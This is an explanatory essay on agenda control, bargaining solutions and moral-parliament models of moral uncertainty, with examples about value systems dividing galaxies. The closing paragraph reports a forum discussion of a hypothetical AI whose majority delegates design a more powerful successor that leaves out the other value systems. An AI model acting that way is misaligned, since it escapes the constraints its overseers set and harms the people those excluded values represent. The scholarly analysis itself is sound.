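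In a 2025 field experiment, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of the order in which people see posts. They used a language model to find hostile partisan posts in the feeds of about 1,200 users of the social network X, and moved those posts up or down for ten days. Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, and the users were reading posts rather than choosing among proposals. But every voting procedure depends on members' preferences, and a system that orders what members read before a vote may change those preferences slightly.

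### What makes a setter stronger or weaker

An agenda setter's power can depend on what voters know. In 1982 Radu Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal argued that voters in Oregon were often unaware of how much state aid their schools received, which let officials spend the aid on top of whatever local taxes the voters approved. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) looked for vote trading based on reciprocity in anonymous committees where one member alone decided the order of separate proposals. Controlling the order benefited that member most when members could see how each person had voted, probably because they could then return favours. A secret ballot might therefore weaken a chair, but it would also make it harder for claimants to check that their delegates had kept their promises.

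Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman found in 2014 that proposers took larger shares when members of a bargaining group could exchange messages before a proposal. The shares were then much nearer to Baron and Ferejohn's prediction. Members used the messages to compete for a place in the coalition, and so told the proposer how little they would accept. Discussion protects voters only if they use it to act together, for example by warning each other about a setter's trick or agreeing to resist it.

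Repeated play also has mixed effects, because people who will meet again can punish a greedy proposer, but a proposer can also build a lasting coalition. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020) compared groups that picked a new proposer at random each period with groups in which a successful proposer stayed in office as long as a majority agreed. Theory predicted no difference, but the groups that could keep their proposer had more stable coalitions, more persistent power and greater inequality over time. In talks about space, the excluded minority may therefore do worse under a chair whom a majority can keep in office than under one chosen by lottery.

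Norms of fairness limit setters most when an obviously fair option is available. *Fairness in Majority Rule Games with a Core* (Eavey and Miller, 1984) argued that committees can care about whether an outcome is fair as well as whether it can survive a majority vote. An equal split of cash among strangers is easy to recognise as fair, but value systems may disagree about whether an equal split means equal numbers of galaxies, equal gains over the default or shares in proportion to supporters. A setter can then defend whichever version suits it. Participants in the experiments also earned money for themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how delegates would act if they believed that taking more for their cause was a moral duty.

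Rivals who can make proposals limit a setter more directly, but adding rivals is not enough, because what they want and whether they can amend proposals also matter. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, gave three-person committees more than one bureau that could propose, and concluded that duplicating a bureau's functions was insufficient. Two bureaus that both want a large budget have little reason to offer a small one. In 2003, Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer studied five-person groups and found that an open rule, which allows amendments, led to more equal divisions than a closed rule but also to longer delays. Proposers still received more than their partners under both rules.

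A bad default gives a setter power only if voters believe it will take effect. Oregon's school districts could hold another election after a budget failed, so rejecting the first offer did not necessarily close the schools. Voters who expected a smaller second offer had a reason to reject the first. If a charter for space went to a single, final vote, voters could not reject it in the hope of getting a better offer later.

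## Bargaining: who is a party and what happens without a deal

A majority can bind people who voted against its decision, but a bargain requires every party to agree, and any one of them can bring about the default by refusing. The standard mathematical model of bargaining comes from a 1950 paper by John Nash. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains that the model consists of the payoffs the parties could reach by agreement and the payoffs they get without one. A bargaining rule selects an agreement for every such problem. Some people read a rule as a prediction of what rational negotiators will do, and others as advice to an arbitrator.

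### The Nash solution

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the default, which is what they get without a deal. Suppose A and B divide one unit of resources, each party's payoff equals its share, and the default is worth *a* to A and *b* to B. If A receives *x*, the product is (*x* − *a*)(1 − *x* − *b*). It is largest when the two gains are equal, so each party gets its default plus half of the surplus, 1 − *a* − *b*. A's share is therefore (1 + *a* − *b*)/2.

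| Default for A | Default for B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The parties, the resources and the rule are the same in every row. Anyone who can guarantee A 0.9 without a deal has determined almost the whole outcome before the talks begin. Bargaining theorists do not generally see this as a defect. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* even adopts the axiom that a party's payoff must rise when its default improves.

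Nash proved that his solution is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Pareto optimality: no other available agreement would benefit one party without harming another.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's position, all parties get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: the units and the zero point in which a party measures its payoffs make no difference to the agreement.
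- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, it remains the choice.

For two parties, the proof starts by choosing units so that the default is (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1). No available agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a larger product of payoffs. The original problem therefore fits inside a symmetric one in which payoffs add up to at most 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require any rule that meets the conditions to choose (1, 1) in this larger problem. Contraction independence then requires the rule to choose (1, 1) in the original problem too, which has fewer options but still includes (1, 1).

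Because of scale invariance, a value system cannot get more by declaring that everything matters a thousand times more to it than to others, but it can get more by hiding its aversion to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If both payoffs change in proportion to the tariff, they settle on 1/2. If the country's payoff is instead the square root of the tariff, which makes the country more averse to risk, they settle on 1/3. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved in 1979 that, when two parties bargain over a single good under the Nash rule, each does best by claiming to be as tolerant of risk as it plausibly can. Whoever writes down what a value system wants, and how much risk it would accept to get it, therefore influences its share.

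### Counting the parties

Three parties with defaults of zero get a third each, and if a gatekeeper bars one of them, the other two get half each. A chair can produce a similar shift without barring anyone by counting two parties as one. Suppose the parties are two schools of hedonists and one group of preservationists. If the chair counts each separately, the hedonists get two-thirds in total. If the chair counts the two schools as one party, the hedonists get half, and the preservationists' share rises from a third to a half.

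John Harsanyi pointed out this effect in 1977. Economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox, because people usually expect to gain strength by bargaining together. A group can also gain by splitting up. Hedonists who enter as nine schools against one group of preservationists get nine-tenths.

Under the Nash solution, the hedonists get a larger share by splitting into two schools, even if the schools have the same aims and are arguably one party. Suppose both schools care only about the hedonists' combined share, *x*, and not about which of them controls a galaxy. The product of the three gains is then *x* × *x* × (1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is two-thirds.

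The paradox depends on every party having a veto. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues model a coalition as a single player that combines its members' preferences. Under their solution, forming a coalition never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gets anything unless everyone agrees, but it can help them when smaller groups can gain something on their own. For instance, if any two of three claimants could divide the galaxies without the third, two that merged could take everything.

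*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) builds on Chae and Heidhues's explanation that people who merge give up several "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga models the right to talk as the right to make a proposal, and restores it by making a coalition's chance of proposing proportional to its size. He applies this to a three-person economy in which people hold different information. If every coalition is equally likely to propose, two people who join forces lower their expected payoffs from about 1.135 to 1.125 each. If the chance of proposing is proportional to size, joining forces raises their payoffs to about 1.167 each.

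Weights can do the same in Nash's formula. The weighted version raises each party's gain to an exponent representing its bargaining power, then multiplies the results. It meets all of Nash's conditions except symmetry. If the merged hedonists have a weight of two-thirds and the preservationists one-third, the hedonists get their two-thirds back. But someone must choose the weights, and counting schools, believers or wealth would give different ones. Weighting moral theories by their probability raises further problems, which belong to the design of moral parliaments.

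Allies can also protect themselves by refusing to merge completely. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, considers one party whose payoff is proportional to its share and two whose payoffs are the square roots of theirs. Under the Nash solution, the first gets a half and the others a quarter each. If the other two send a single representative with the same square-root payoff, their combined share falls from a half to a third. If they instead sign a contract about how to divide their joint winnings and continue to bargain separately, the contract can make one of them as tough a negotiator as the first party, and the pair then averages two-thirds. So a chair who requires similar value systems to bargain through a single representative may substantially reduce their share.

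### Adding and removing options

Some writers call contraction independence the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but unlike Arrow's condition of that name, it compares a longer menu with a shorter one. It protects parties against a gatekeeper, because removing options changes the result only if the gatekeeper removes the agreement that the rule would have chosen. Suppose A and B both have a default of zero and the gatekeeper removes every division that gives A more than half. The Nash solution still gives each of them half.

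Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the main rival to Nash's rule in 1975, and it lacks this protection. Their rule first finds each party's best payoff, the most it could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below their default. It then moves every party the same fraction of the way from its default to its best payoff, and makes that fraction as large as possible. When all divisions are available, A and B again get half each. After the gatekeeper's cut, A's best payoff is 0.5 and B's is 1, so A gets a third and B gets two-thirds. A loses a sixth of the total because the gatekeeper deleted options that A would not have obtained anyway.

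Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to Nash's condition because his solution can leave a party worse off when the options available to it improve. Suppose hedonists and preservationists can choose one of three plans or a lottery among them. The hedonists' favourite is worth 100 to them and 0 to the preservationists, the preservationists' favourite has the values reversed, and a compromise is worth 75 to each. The Nash solution is the compromise. If a plan worth 100 to the hedonists and 70 to the preservationists is added, the Nash solution moves to it, because the product of its payoffs is 7,000, against 5,625 for the compromise. The preservationists fall from 75 to 70, even though, for any given payoff to the hedonists, the new menu offers the preservationists at least as much as the old one did.

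Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule prevents this through a condition they called individual monotonicity, which means that new options cannot harm a party if they leave the other parties' best payoffs unchanged. In the example, it selects a lottery with about a 77 per cent chance of the new plan and a 23 per cent chance of the preservationists' favourite, which is worth about 77 to each side. The two rules therefore give agenda setters different powers. An agenda setter who can only remove losing options has no power under the Nash solution but may have some under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Under the Nash solution, one who can draft new plans can reduce another party's payoff even while expanding the possibilities for everyone.

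Neither condition compares negotiations with different parties or different defaults. Kıbrıs notes that all the standard rules treat two negotiations alike if they have the same possible payoffs and the same default, even if they differ in other ways. So if a gatekeeper has barred a third claimant, the remaining two face the same problem as if the third had never existed.

### Late arrivals

In 1983 the economist William Thomson proposed population monotonicity, which requires that nobody already present gains when a newcomer joins and the resources stay the same. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* expresses this as a duty on everybody to contribute if supporting the newcomer requires sacrifices. The paper proves that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is the only one that meets this condition together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, anonymity and continuity.

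The Nash solution can violate it. Suppose hedonists and preservationists have agreed to split a cluster of galaxies equally. A third group then arrives that wants no territory but would like the hedonists to have exactly 60 per cent. The value it places on other divisions falls linearly to zero at the points where one side gets everything. The Nash solution for all three parties gives the hedonists 60 per cent and the preservationists 40, so the preservationists lose a fifth of their share to the hedonists because the newcomers arrived. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would still give the original two half each.

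Population monotonicity applies only after the others have admitted the newcomer. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) describes the newcomer as someone "recognized to have claims as legitimate as everyone else's", without saying who must recognise those claims. The condition may even make admission less likely. The hedonists in the example would sponsor the newcomers under the Nash solution, but under a rule that meets the condition, no existing party gains from a new one when resources are fixed. A newcomer would then have to rely on other parties' sense of justice or bring something valuable, such as ships or knowledge.

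### Four defaults for space

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, assumes that parties will fight if they don't make a deal. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce wild animals' suffering even if most habitats disappear. Both race to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values. Each side scores 100 for winning and 0 for losing, so with even odds each expects 50. They might instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals but keep those the ecologists care about most, which might be worth 60 to each side. Neither would accept a deal worth less than it expects from fighting. Tomasik concludes that compromises inevitably reflect power, even though this conflicts with most people's ideas of fairness.

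He also works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the welfarists receive *W*, the ecologists can receive at most 100 − *W*²/100. The Nash product is largest when the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Measured on each side's own scale, the welfarists gain more from the deal (14 points against 8), but they still end up with far less because they would expect much less without one.

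The same curve applies if utilitarians, who value every galaxy equally, divide a stock of galaxies with traditionalists, whose payoff grows with the square root of their share. The traditionalists therefore value a quarter of the galaxies half as much as all of them. If neither group values unused galaxies and a fight destroys nothing, the Nash solution gives the following divisions.

| Default | Utilitarians' share | Traditionalists' share |
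|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use any galaxy | 67% | 33% |
| A fight that the utilitarians have an 80% chance of winning | 89% | 11% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| A lottery that gives each group an equal chance of taking everything | 63% | 37% |

Without a deal, the status quo continues and nobody uses distant galaxies. This favours whoever would lose least from that outcome. The traditionalists badly need their first few galaxies, so they make larger concessions. Preservationists would benefit most if they were a party to the bargaining, because they could keep every galaxy untouched by refusing to sign.

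A default based on force favours the strong and gives everyone a reason to become stronger. In the division of one unit, a party that improves its default by 0.1 gains 0.05 in the final deal. A default of equal shares favours weak claimants. In this example it is also the final deal, because there is only one kind of good and any change would leave one side worse off. If the groups wanted different kinds of galaxies, they could trade after the equal division. Equal shares also raise again the question of what to count, since an equal division among people could differ greatly from one among value systems.

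A lottery over dictators puts the traditionalists in a weaker bargaining position than equal shares do, though both defaults look even-handed. The utilitarians value the two equally, but the traditionalists value equal shares at 71 out of 100 and an even chance of everything or nothing at only 50. The lottery therefore makes the traditionalists more anxious for a deal, and their share falls from 50 to 37 per cent. Some groups might prefer the lottery to any compromise. Tomasik's example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and who would therefore prefer an even chance of all the matter in the universe to a guaranteed half. Bargaining theorists use this kind of lottery to set a minimum standard called midpoint domination, which requires that each party get at least what it would expect from an even chance of its own best outcome or the other party's.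 *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* notes that every standard solution meets this requirement in the simplest problems.

The strongest reason to treat force as the default is that the default must be something any party can bring about alone. A charter can specify equal shares if talks fail, but a group that expects 80 per cent from fighting will accept half only if somebody can stop it from fighting. Without such an enforcer, the real default is whatever the strongest parties would do. An enforcer can choose among the four defaults, and so has much of the agenda setter's power.

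The choice of default matters most when compromise creates little value. Tomasik observes that if two parties want completely incompatible things and are indifferent to risk, they gain nothing from a deal, because a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources is worth the same as a two-thirds chance of getting them all. The default then decides the entire outcome. When there are larger gains to share, the default decides only where bargaining starts, and a party may have other ways to bargain. In one of his examples, a group that wants to make staples can design them to hold paperclips. It can then offer to include paperclips for a rival that wants them, and ask for more in return than its military strength would justify.

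One response is to let the bargaining rule select the default. *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2011) extends Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule to problems with no default given in advance, where a solution specifies both a compromise and a disagreement outcome. Such a rule would prevent a chair from picking a convenient default after seeing who is taking part, but the parties would first have to agree on the rule, and they would need a default for that negotiation too.

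### Threats

A party can gain as much by making the default worse for others as by making it better for itself. Suppose A and B both start with a default of zero, and A credibly threatens to do something that B considers as bad as losing 0.4 of the resources. A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the same as if A's own default had risen to 0.4. If carrying out the threat would also leave A 0.1 worse off, A still gets 0.65. If the threat is as bad for B as losing all the resources and does A no harm, A gets everything.

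In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he sees no value in. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People who hate certain outcomes more than others do are especially easy to extort, because a threat that takes little to carry out can do what they consider great damage.

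Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. They argue that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value while using only a small fraction of its resources. They therefore favour trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices, but they are not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that did so, or that it would last. They acknowledge that they have not studied the subject in depth. There is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

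An arbitrator could disregard threats and calculate every deal from a default of zero. That would remove the incentive to make threats, provided the arbitrator could also protect parties who ignored them. But the arbitrator would have to decide what counts as a threat. If hedonists announce that without a deal they will fill the nearest galaxies with blissful minds, they may be describing what they want to do, while preservationists would see the plan as destroying what they value most.

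### Early and late deals

When a negotiation takes place can matter as much as the formula it uses. Forethought argues that people will bargain differently once they are rich. Suppose, for example, that the traditionalists value the first 1 per cent of galaxies at 100 points in total and each further per cent at 1 point, while the utilitarians value every per cent at 1 point.

| When the groups bargain | Traditionalists' share | Utilitarians' share |
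|---|---|---|
| Before either group has any galaxies | 1% | 99% |
| After the traditionalists have secured 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

In the early negotiation, the traditionalists risk losing the galaxies that matter most to them, so the Nash solution gives them only those galaxies. In the later one, they keep those galaxies with or without a deal, and both groups value the remaining 99 per cent in the same way and split it equally. The utilitarians would want to bargain early and the traditionalists late, so whoever sets the date can favour either side.

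A group's power can also grow or shrink while it waits. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to spread, so he would not accept a small concession for that cause now. He compares the decision to startup founders choosing between selling and holding out for more. He notes that Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and that its market value had fallen below that by 2012.

Tomasik favours an early deal on dividing space as a whole, which he thinks would be easiest to reach before the first self-replicating probes leave. The factions could then either take separate regions or agree on a single mixture of their values to send everywhere. Later negotiations would be extremely slow. If representatives from all over the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light years across, met at its centre, the most distant regions would need about 110 million years to send someone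 and hear the result. But the minds carrying out an early deal would have to keep the same goals for billions of years. Tomasik doubts that they could, and thinks galaxies out of contact with one another might develop different values and eventually come into conflict.

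## Which moral theories get seats in a moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed that a person who gives some weight to several moral theories decide how to act by imagining a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it (the probability they assign to its being true). The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. Someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede other issues in exchange for the donations.

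Bostrom would have the delegates believe that a lottery settles each vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Suppose 60 delegates favour one plan and 40 favour another, and each side scores its own plan at 100 and the other at 0. If the majority knew the real rule, it would have no reason to compromise. Because they believe in the lottery, the two sides expect average scores of 60 and 40, so both prefer a compromise worth 75 to each. If nobody has put that compromise on the agenda, the larger side gets 100 and the smaller gets 0.

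Bostrom and his collaborator Toby Ord did not specify how to choose the options that delegates vote on. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an attempt on the forum LessWrong to formalise the model, quotes Bostrom's remark that "we have not defined the rule by which the agenda is set". One contributor noted that if bills come up in a fixed order, delegates have a reason to bargain over the order. Another pointed out that if delegates report only rankings, adding a bill to donate 39.9 per cent of income alongside one to donate 40 per cent could shift the compromise.

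### Proportional chances and common-sense motions

Newberry and Ord (2021) give a fuller version of Bostrom's proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Delegates believe that a lottery, called "proportional chances voting", will decide each motion, but the option with the most votes wins, as in Bostrom's version. Before voting, delegates may trade votes across motions, agree on compromises and introduce new options.

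In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty delegates in her moral parliament care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also count vertebrates, but not clams, and want the linguine. Ten count all animals and want the curry. The remaining 20 object only to pork. Kira would order the pie if she followed her most likely theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

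Delegates' right to introduce options weakens an agenda setter considerably, since any delegate who thinks of a compromise can propose it. But somebody still decides which motions the parliament considers. Newberry and Ord leave this to common sense: a person should convene the parliament when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined. They observe that rival approaches also take the decision and its options as given. That is reasonable for everyday choices, such as what to have for dinner, but it gives little guidance to groups dividing space, who may disagree about whether leaving a galaxy alone counts as a decision.

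### Bargaining weighted by credence

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) replaces voting with a weighted Nash solution, in which each theory's gain over a default outcome is raised to the power of the credence in that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, because they bargain only metaphorically. Whoever builds the model must therefore choose the default, and the paper lists several candidates.

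The choice of theories can affect the outcome more than the credences do. Suppose someone has 90 per cent credence in hedonism and 10 per cent in preservationism, and under each theory, every galaxy put to that theory's preferred use has equal value.

| Default | Galaxies for bliss | Galaxies left wild |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory's worst available outcome | 90% | 10% |
| A lottery over the theories' favourites, weighted by credence | 90% | 10% |
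| Doing nothing | 0% | 100% |

Doing nothing already gives preservationism its best outcome, so any other plan would make it worse off than no deal.

Another approach, from Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), gives each theory's representative a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show why the representatives must also bargain. In their example, Jane splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. If each representative spends half her savings on its favourite cause, the effects cancel out. Both theories rank buying malaria bed nets above this outcome, although neither ranks bed nets first. The representatives can agree on bed nets by bargaining if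 that option is on the list.

### One decision or many

Newberry and Ord note that a motion could cover one dinner, all dinners or every choice in a person's life. Ord worries that if decisions are taken one at a time, delegates cannot give way on a question they care little about in exchange for getting their way on one they care about greatly. The resulting series of decisions can be worse by every theory's standards than another available series.

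Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a numerical example. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give money either to reducing extinction risk or to homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. In each cell, the first number is the utilitarian value and the second is the common-sense value.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
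| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the questions separately, she tosses a coin for each under the Nash approach, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one question, with each theory's worst efficient outcome as the default, she lets two people die and funds work on extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on both theories. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, a utilitarian bloc with 51 of 100 delegates would win both votes if they were held separately, and the result would have a value of −10 on the common-sense theory. A chair who favoured utilitarianism would therefore keep the questions separate.

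Bundling all decisions together removes this problem, but Newberry and Ord concede that a decision covering a whole life would be too complex to give much practical guidance. Very broad deals can also have odd results. In a 2014 post on LessWrong, the programmer Wei Dai imagined a total utilitarian and an egoist who are unsure whether the universe can support a vast amount of computation or a much smaller but still enormous amount. Both gain by agreeing that the utilitarian gives up everything if the universe is small and receives extra money if it is large. Delegates in a moral parliament could trade votes in the same way. If the universe then proves small, the delegates who care most about using its resources have no influence left, even though the person's credence in their theories has not changed. Dai asked whether someone who still cares about those resources should honour deals that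 their delegates would have made. If so, a theory's influence depends not only on its seats but also on when bargaining began and what people then believed about the resources in space.

### Comparison with expected choiceworthiness

The main alternative to the parliament is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a theory gives for an option. One multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. This requires the theories' scores to be on a common scale. One way to achieve this is to rescale the scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory.

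Both this method and Nash bargaining can be manipulated through bad options. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah is choosing a project to fund.

| Project | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories and the Nash default is each theory's worst available outcome. Both methods choose disease eradication from the first three projects, but switch to cash transfers once someone adds the experiments. The experiments stretch the all-species theory's scale, so its preference for eradication over cash shrinks from half the scale to a fourteenth, while the humans-only theory's opposite preference stays at a tenth. A delegate for the humans-only theory could therefore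 gain by nominating a project that nobody would choose.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out of the calculation of the default, or the scale, any option that is worse than another option for at least one theory and better for none. This excludes the rat experiments, but if they produced a medical benefit worth 11 to the humans-only theory, the calculation would include them and cash transfers would again win under both methods.

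The methods differ more when theories must share something divisible. If value rises in proportion to spending, maximising expected choiceworthiness gives everything to one cause unless there is an exact tie. The Nash approach can divide the money, but it ranks a weighted coin toss for the whole sum equally, which people who want to split their donations would probably not accept. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, but in the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

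### One utilitarianism or fifty

The rule of following the single most likely theory is very sensitive to how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord describe a person with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten variants, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each variant gets only 9 per cent, so under this rule the person should be an egoist.

The parliament avoids this problem because ten variants with nine delegates each can vote together just as one theory with 90 delegates would. The Nash version also avoids it, since *x*<sup>0.3</sup> × *x*<sup>0.2</sup> = *x*<sup>0.5</sup>. Dividing one credence among identical theories therefore doesn't change the result, but if every party gets equal weight, hedonists can increase their share by splitting into two parties.

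This protection has limits. Newberry and Ord assume the variants agree about the choice at hand. If the ten utilitarian schools each backed a different plan for a galaxy, ten egoists would be the largest bloc. Similar schools that believe in the lottery have a reason to unite behind one plan, but they have to find one that enough of them can accept.

The number of variants can also affect the credences themselves. A person who divides their credence equally among utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics gives utilitarianism a third. If the list has fifty kinds of utilitarianism but only one kind each of Kantianism and virtue ethics, an equal division gives utilitarianism 96 per cent. Few philosophers would assign credences so crudely, but Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people estimating probabilities lean towards an even spread over the categories they are shown. Anyone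 who drafts a questionnaire about moral credences could therefore influence how many seats each theory gets.

### Theories with very low credence

Newberry and Ord's simplest parliament has 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. A theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent is entitled to a tenth of a delegate, so they suggest enlarging the chamber until every theory has a whole number of delegates. Rounding small theories down to zero would be simpler, but it could exclude a thousand theories with credences of 0.05 per cent each, which together deserve half the seats.

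How much a missing seat matters depends on the decision rule. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can let a theory dominate even when it has only a tiny credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because about 10<sup>19</sup> are alive at once. If she left the view that insects are sentient off her list, she would live very differently. In a parliament, a theory gets no extra delegates for implying higher stakes, so leaving out an unlikely theory usually matters less.

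Nash bargaining offers weaker protection. Suppose hedonism has 99 per cent of the credence and slightly favours plan A over plan B. Preservationism has the other 1 per cent, favours B, and considers the default, which is the outcome if the theories fail to agree, exactly as bad as A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula selects B if, for hedonism, the default is worse than B by more than 99 times the difference between A and B. Hedonism's preference for A hardly counts in this case because it ranks the default so far below both plans.

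A theory that values every option equally causes a different problem. Greaves points out in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that with any credence in such a theory, the Nash approach gives almost no guidance. The theory can never gain anything over the default, so one factor in the product is always zero and every option ties. The obvious solution is to deny indifferent theories a seat, but a theory that values one option even slightly more than another keeps its full weight, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units in which theories measure value.

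### Who lists the theories

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) starts with a decision-maker who already has some credence in each of a set of moral theories. This is a sensible way to isolate the question of how to decide, but it leaves the choice of theories to whoever applies the method.

The method also restricts which kinds of theory can take part. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, every theory must score options consistently with expected utility theory. This excludes theories whose rankings form cycles and theories that judge a gamble only by its worst outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this limitation awkward, since people may have some credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues give Kant's ethics as a plausible example of a theory that only ranks options. On this reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone,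 but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger.

One proposal for including such theories is a Borda count weighted by credence. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. In one example, a judge must choose between convicting a man she believes innocent, ordering a retrial, and acquitting him, which would cause a deadly riot.

| Credence | Ranking | Conviction | Retrial | Acquittal |
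|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict, retry, acquit | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 34% | Retry, acquit, convict | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 31% | Acquit, retry, convict | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | −0.60 | 0.68 | −0.08 |

A retrial wins, although the most likely theory ranks conviction first. MacAskill and colleagues reject rules that always elect a Condorcet winner because raising the credence in a theory can then produce a result that the theory ranks lower. In one of their cases, a theory that ranks option D above option B rises from a sixteenth of the total credence to a quarter, and the winner changes from D to B, so having more seats would give that theory's delegates a worse result.

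MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the Borda rule, which is that the result depends on how one divides up the options. To fix this, MacAskill proposes giving each option a measure, or size, and adding up the measure of the options above and below it instead of counting them. Splitting an option into two versions then splits its measure too. This works if every theory ranks the versions equally, but it can fail if every theory prefers one version to the other, just as weighting similar answers can fail in AI training. Someone must also decide how much measure to give each option.

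Software can supply a ready-made list of worldviews. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released its Moral Parliament Tool, in which users distribute seats among worldviews, select philanthropic projects and choose a voting or bargaining method for allocating a budget. Users can easily see how much the seats and the method affect the allocation. But a user who accepts the presets also accepts the developers' choice of worldviews and projects, and their judgments about how well each project fits each worldview.

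### Whose credences count

A defender of the model can reply that nobody controls which theories get seats, because a person's own credences determine the allocation. This is largely right for one person thinking honestly, since no rival gains by excluding a theory and a good argument can win it more delegates. Even then, someone who would hate to give up meat has a motive not to read about animal ethics.

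The reply is much weaker when a parliament represents a society. Suppose everybody in one society has 60 per cent credence in hedonism and 40 per cent in preservationism, while in another, 60 per cent of people are certain hedonists and the rest are certain preservationists. Average credences are the same in both societies, so the theories get the same seats. But the preservationists in the second society may have a claim to a say regardless of how likely others think their theory is. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, compare theories of how an uncertain individual should act with public reason liberalism, which asks how political decisions can be justified to people who disagree. Averaging also requires somebody to decide whose credences to include, and using experts' credences requires somebody to choose the experts.

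Bostrom's false lottery would also fail in a real parliament. Newberry and Ord accept that the members would eventually notice the deception, and a majority that knows it will win has no reason to bargain. Actually using the lottery would give it a reason, but an option with very little support would then sometimes win.

If developers build a moral parliament into an AI system, they may set the starting credences for everyone its decisions affect. The system might also change the seats later. In the LessWrong discussion, participants in two workshops describe an AI that combines several value systems and is designing a more powerful successor. Delegates with a majority of the votes could agree to leave the other value systems out of the successor. The participants found no voting rule that reliably prevented this, and a special rule for successors would need a definition of "successor" without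 loopholes. Another contributor suggested that delegates might promise in advance never to vote for such a plan, but thought some would refuse if they expected a chance to exclude their opponents first.

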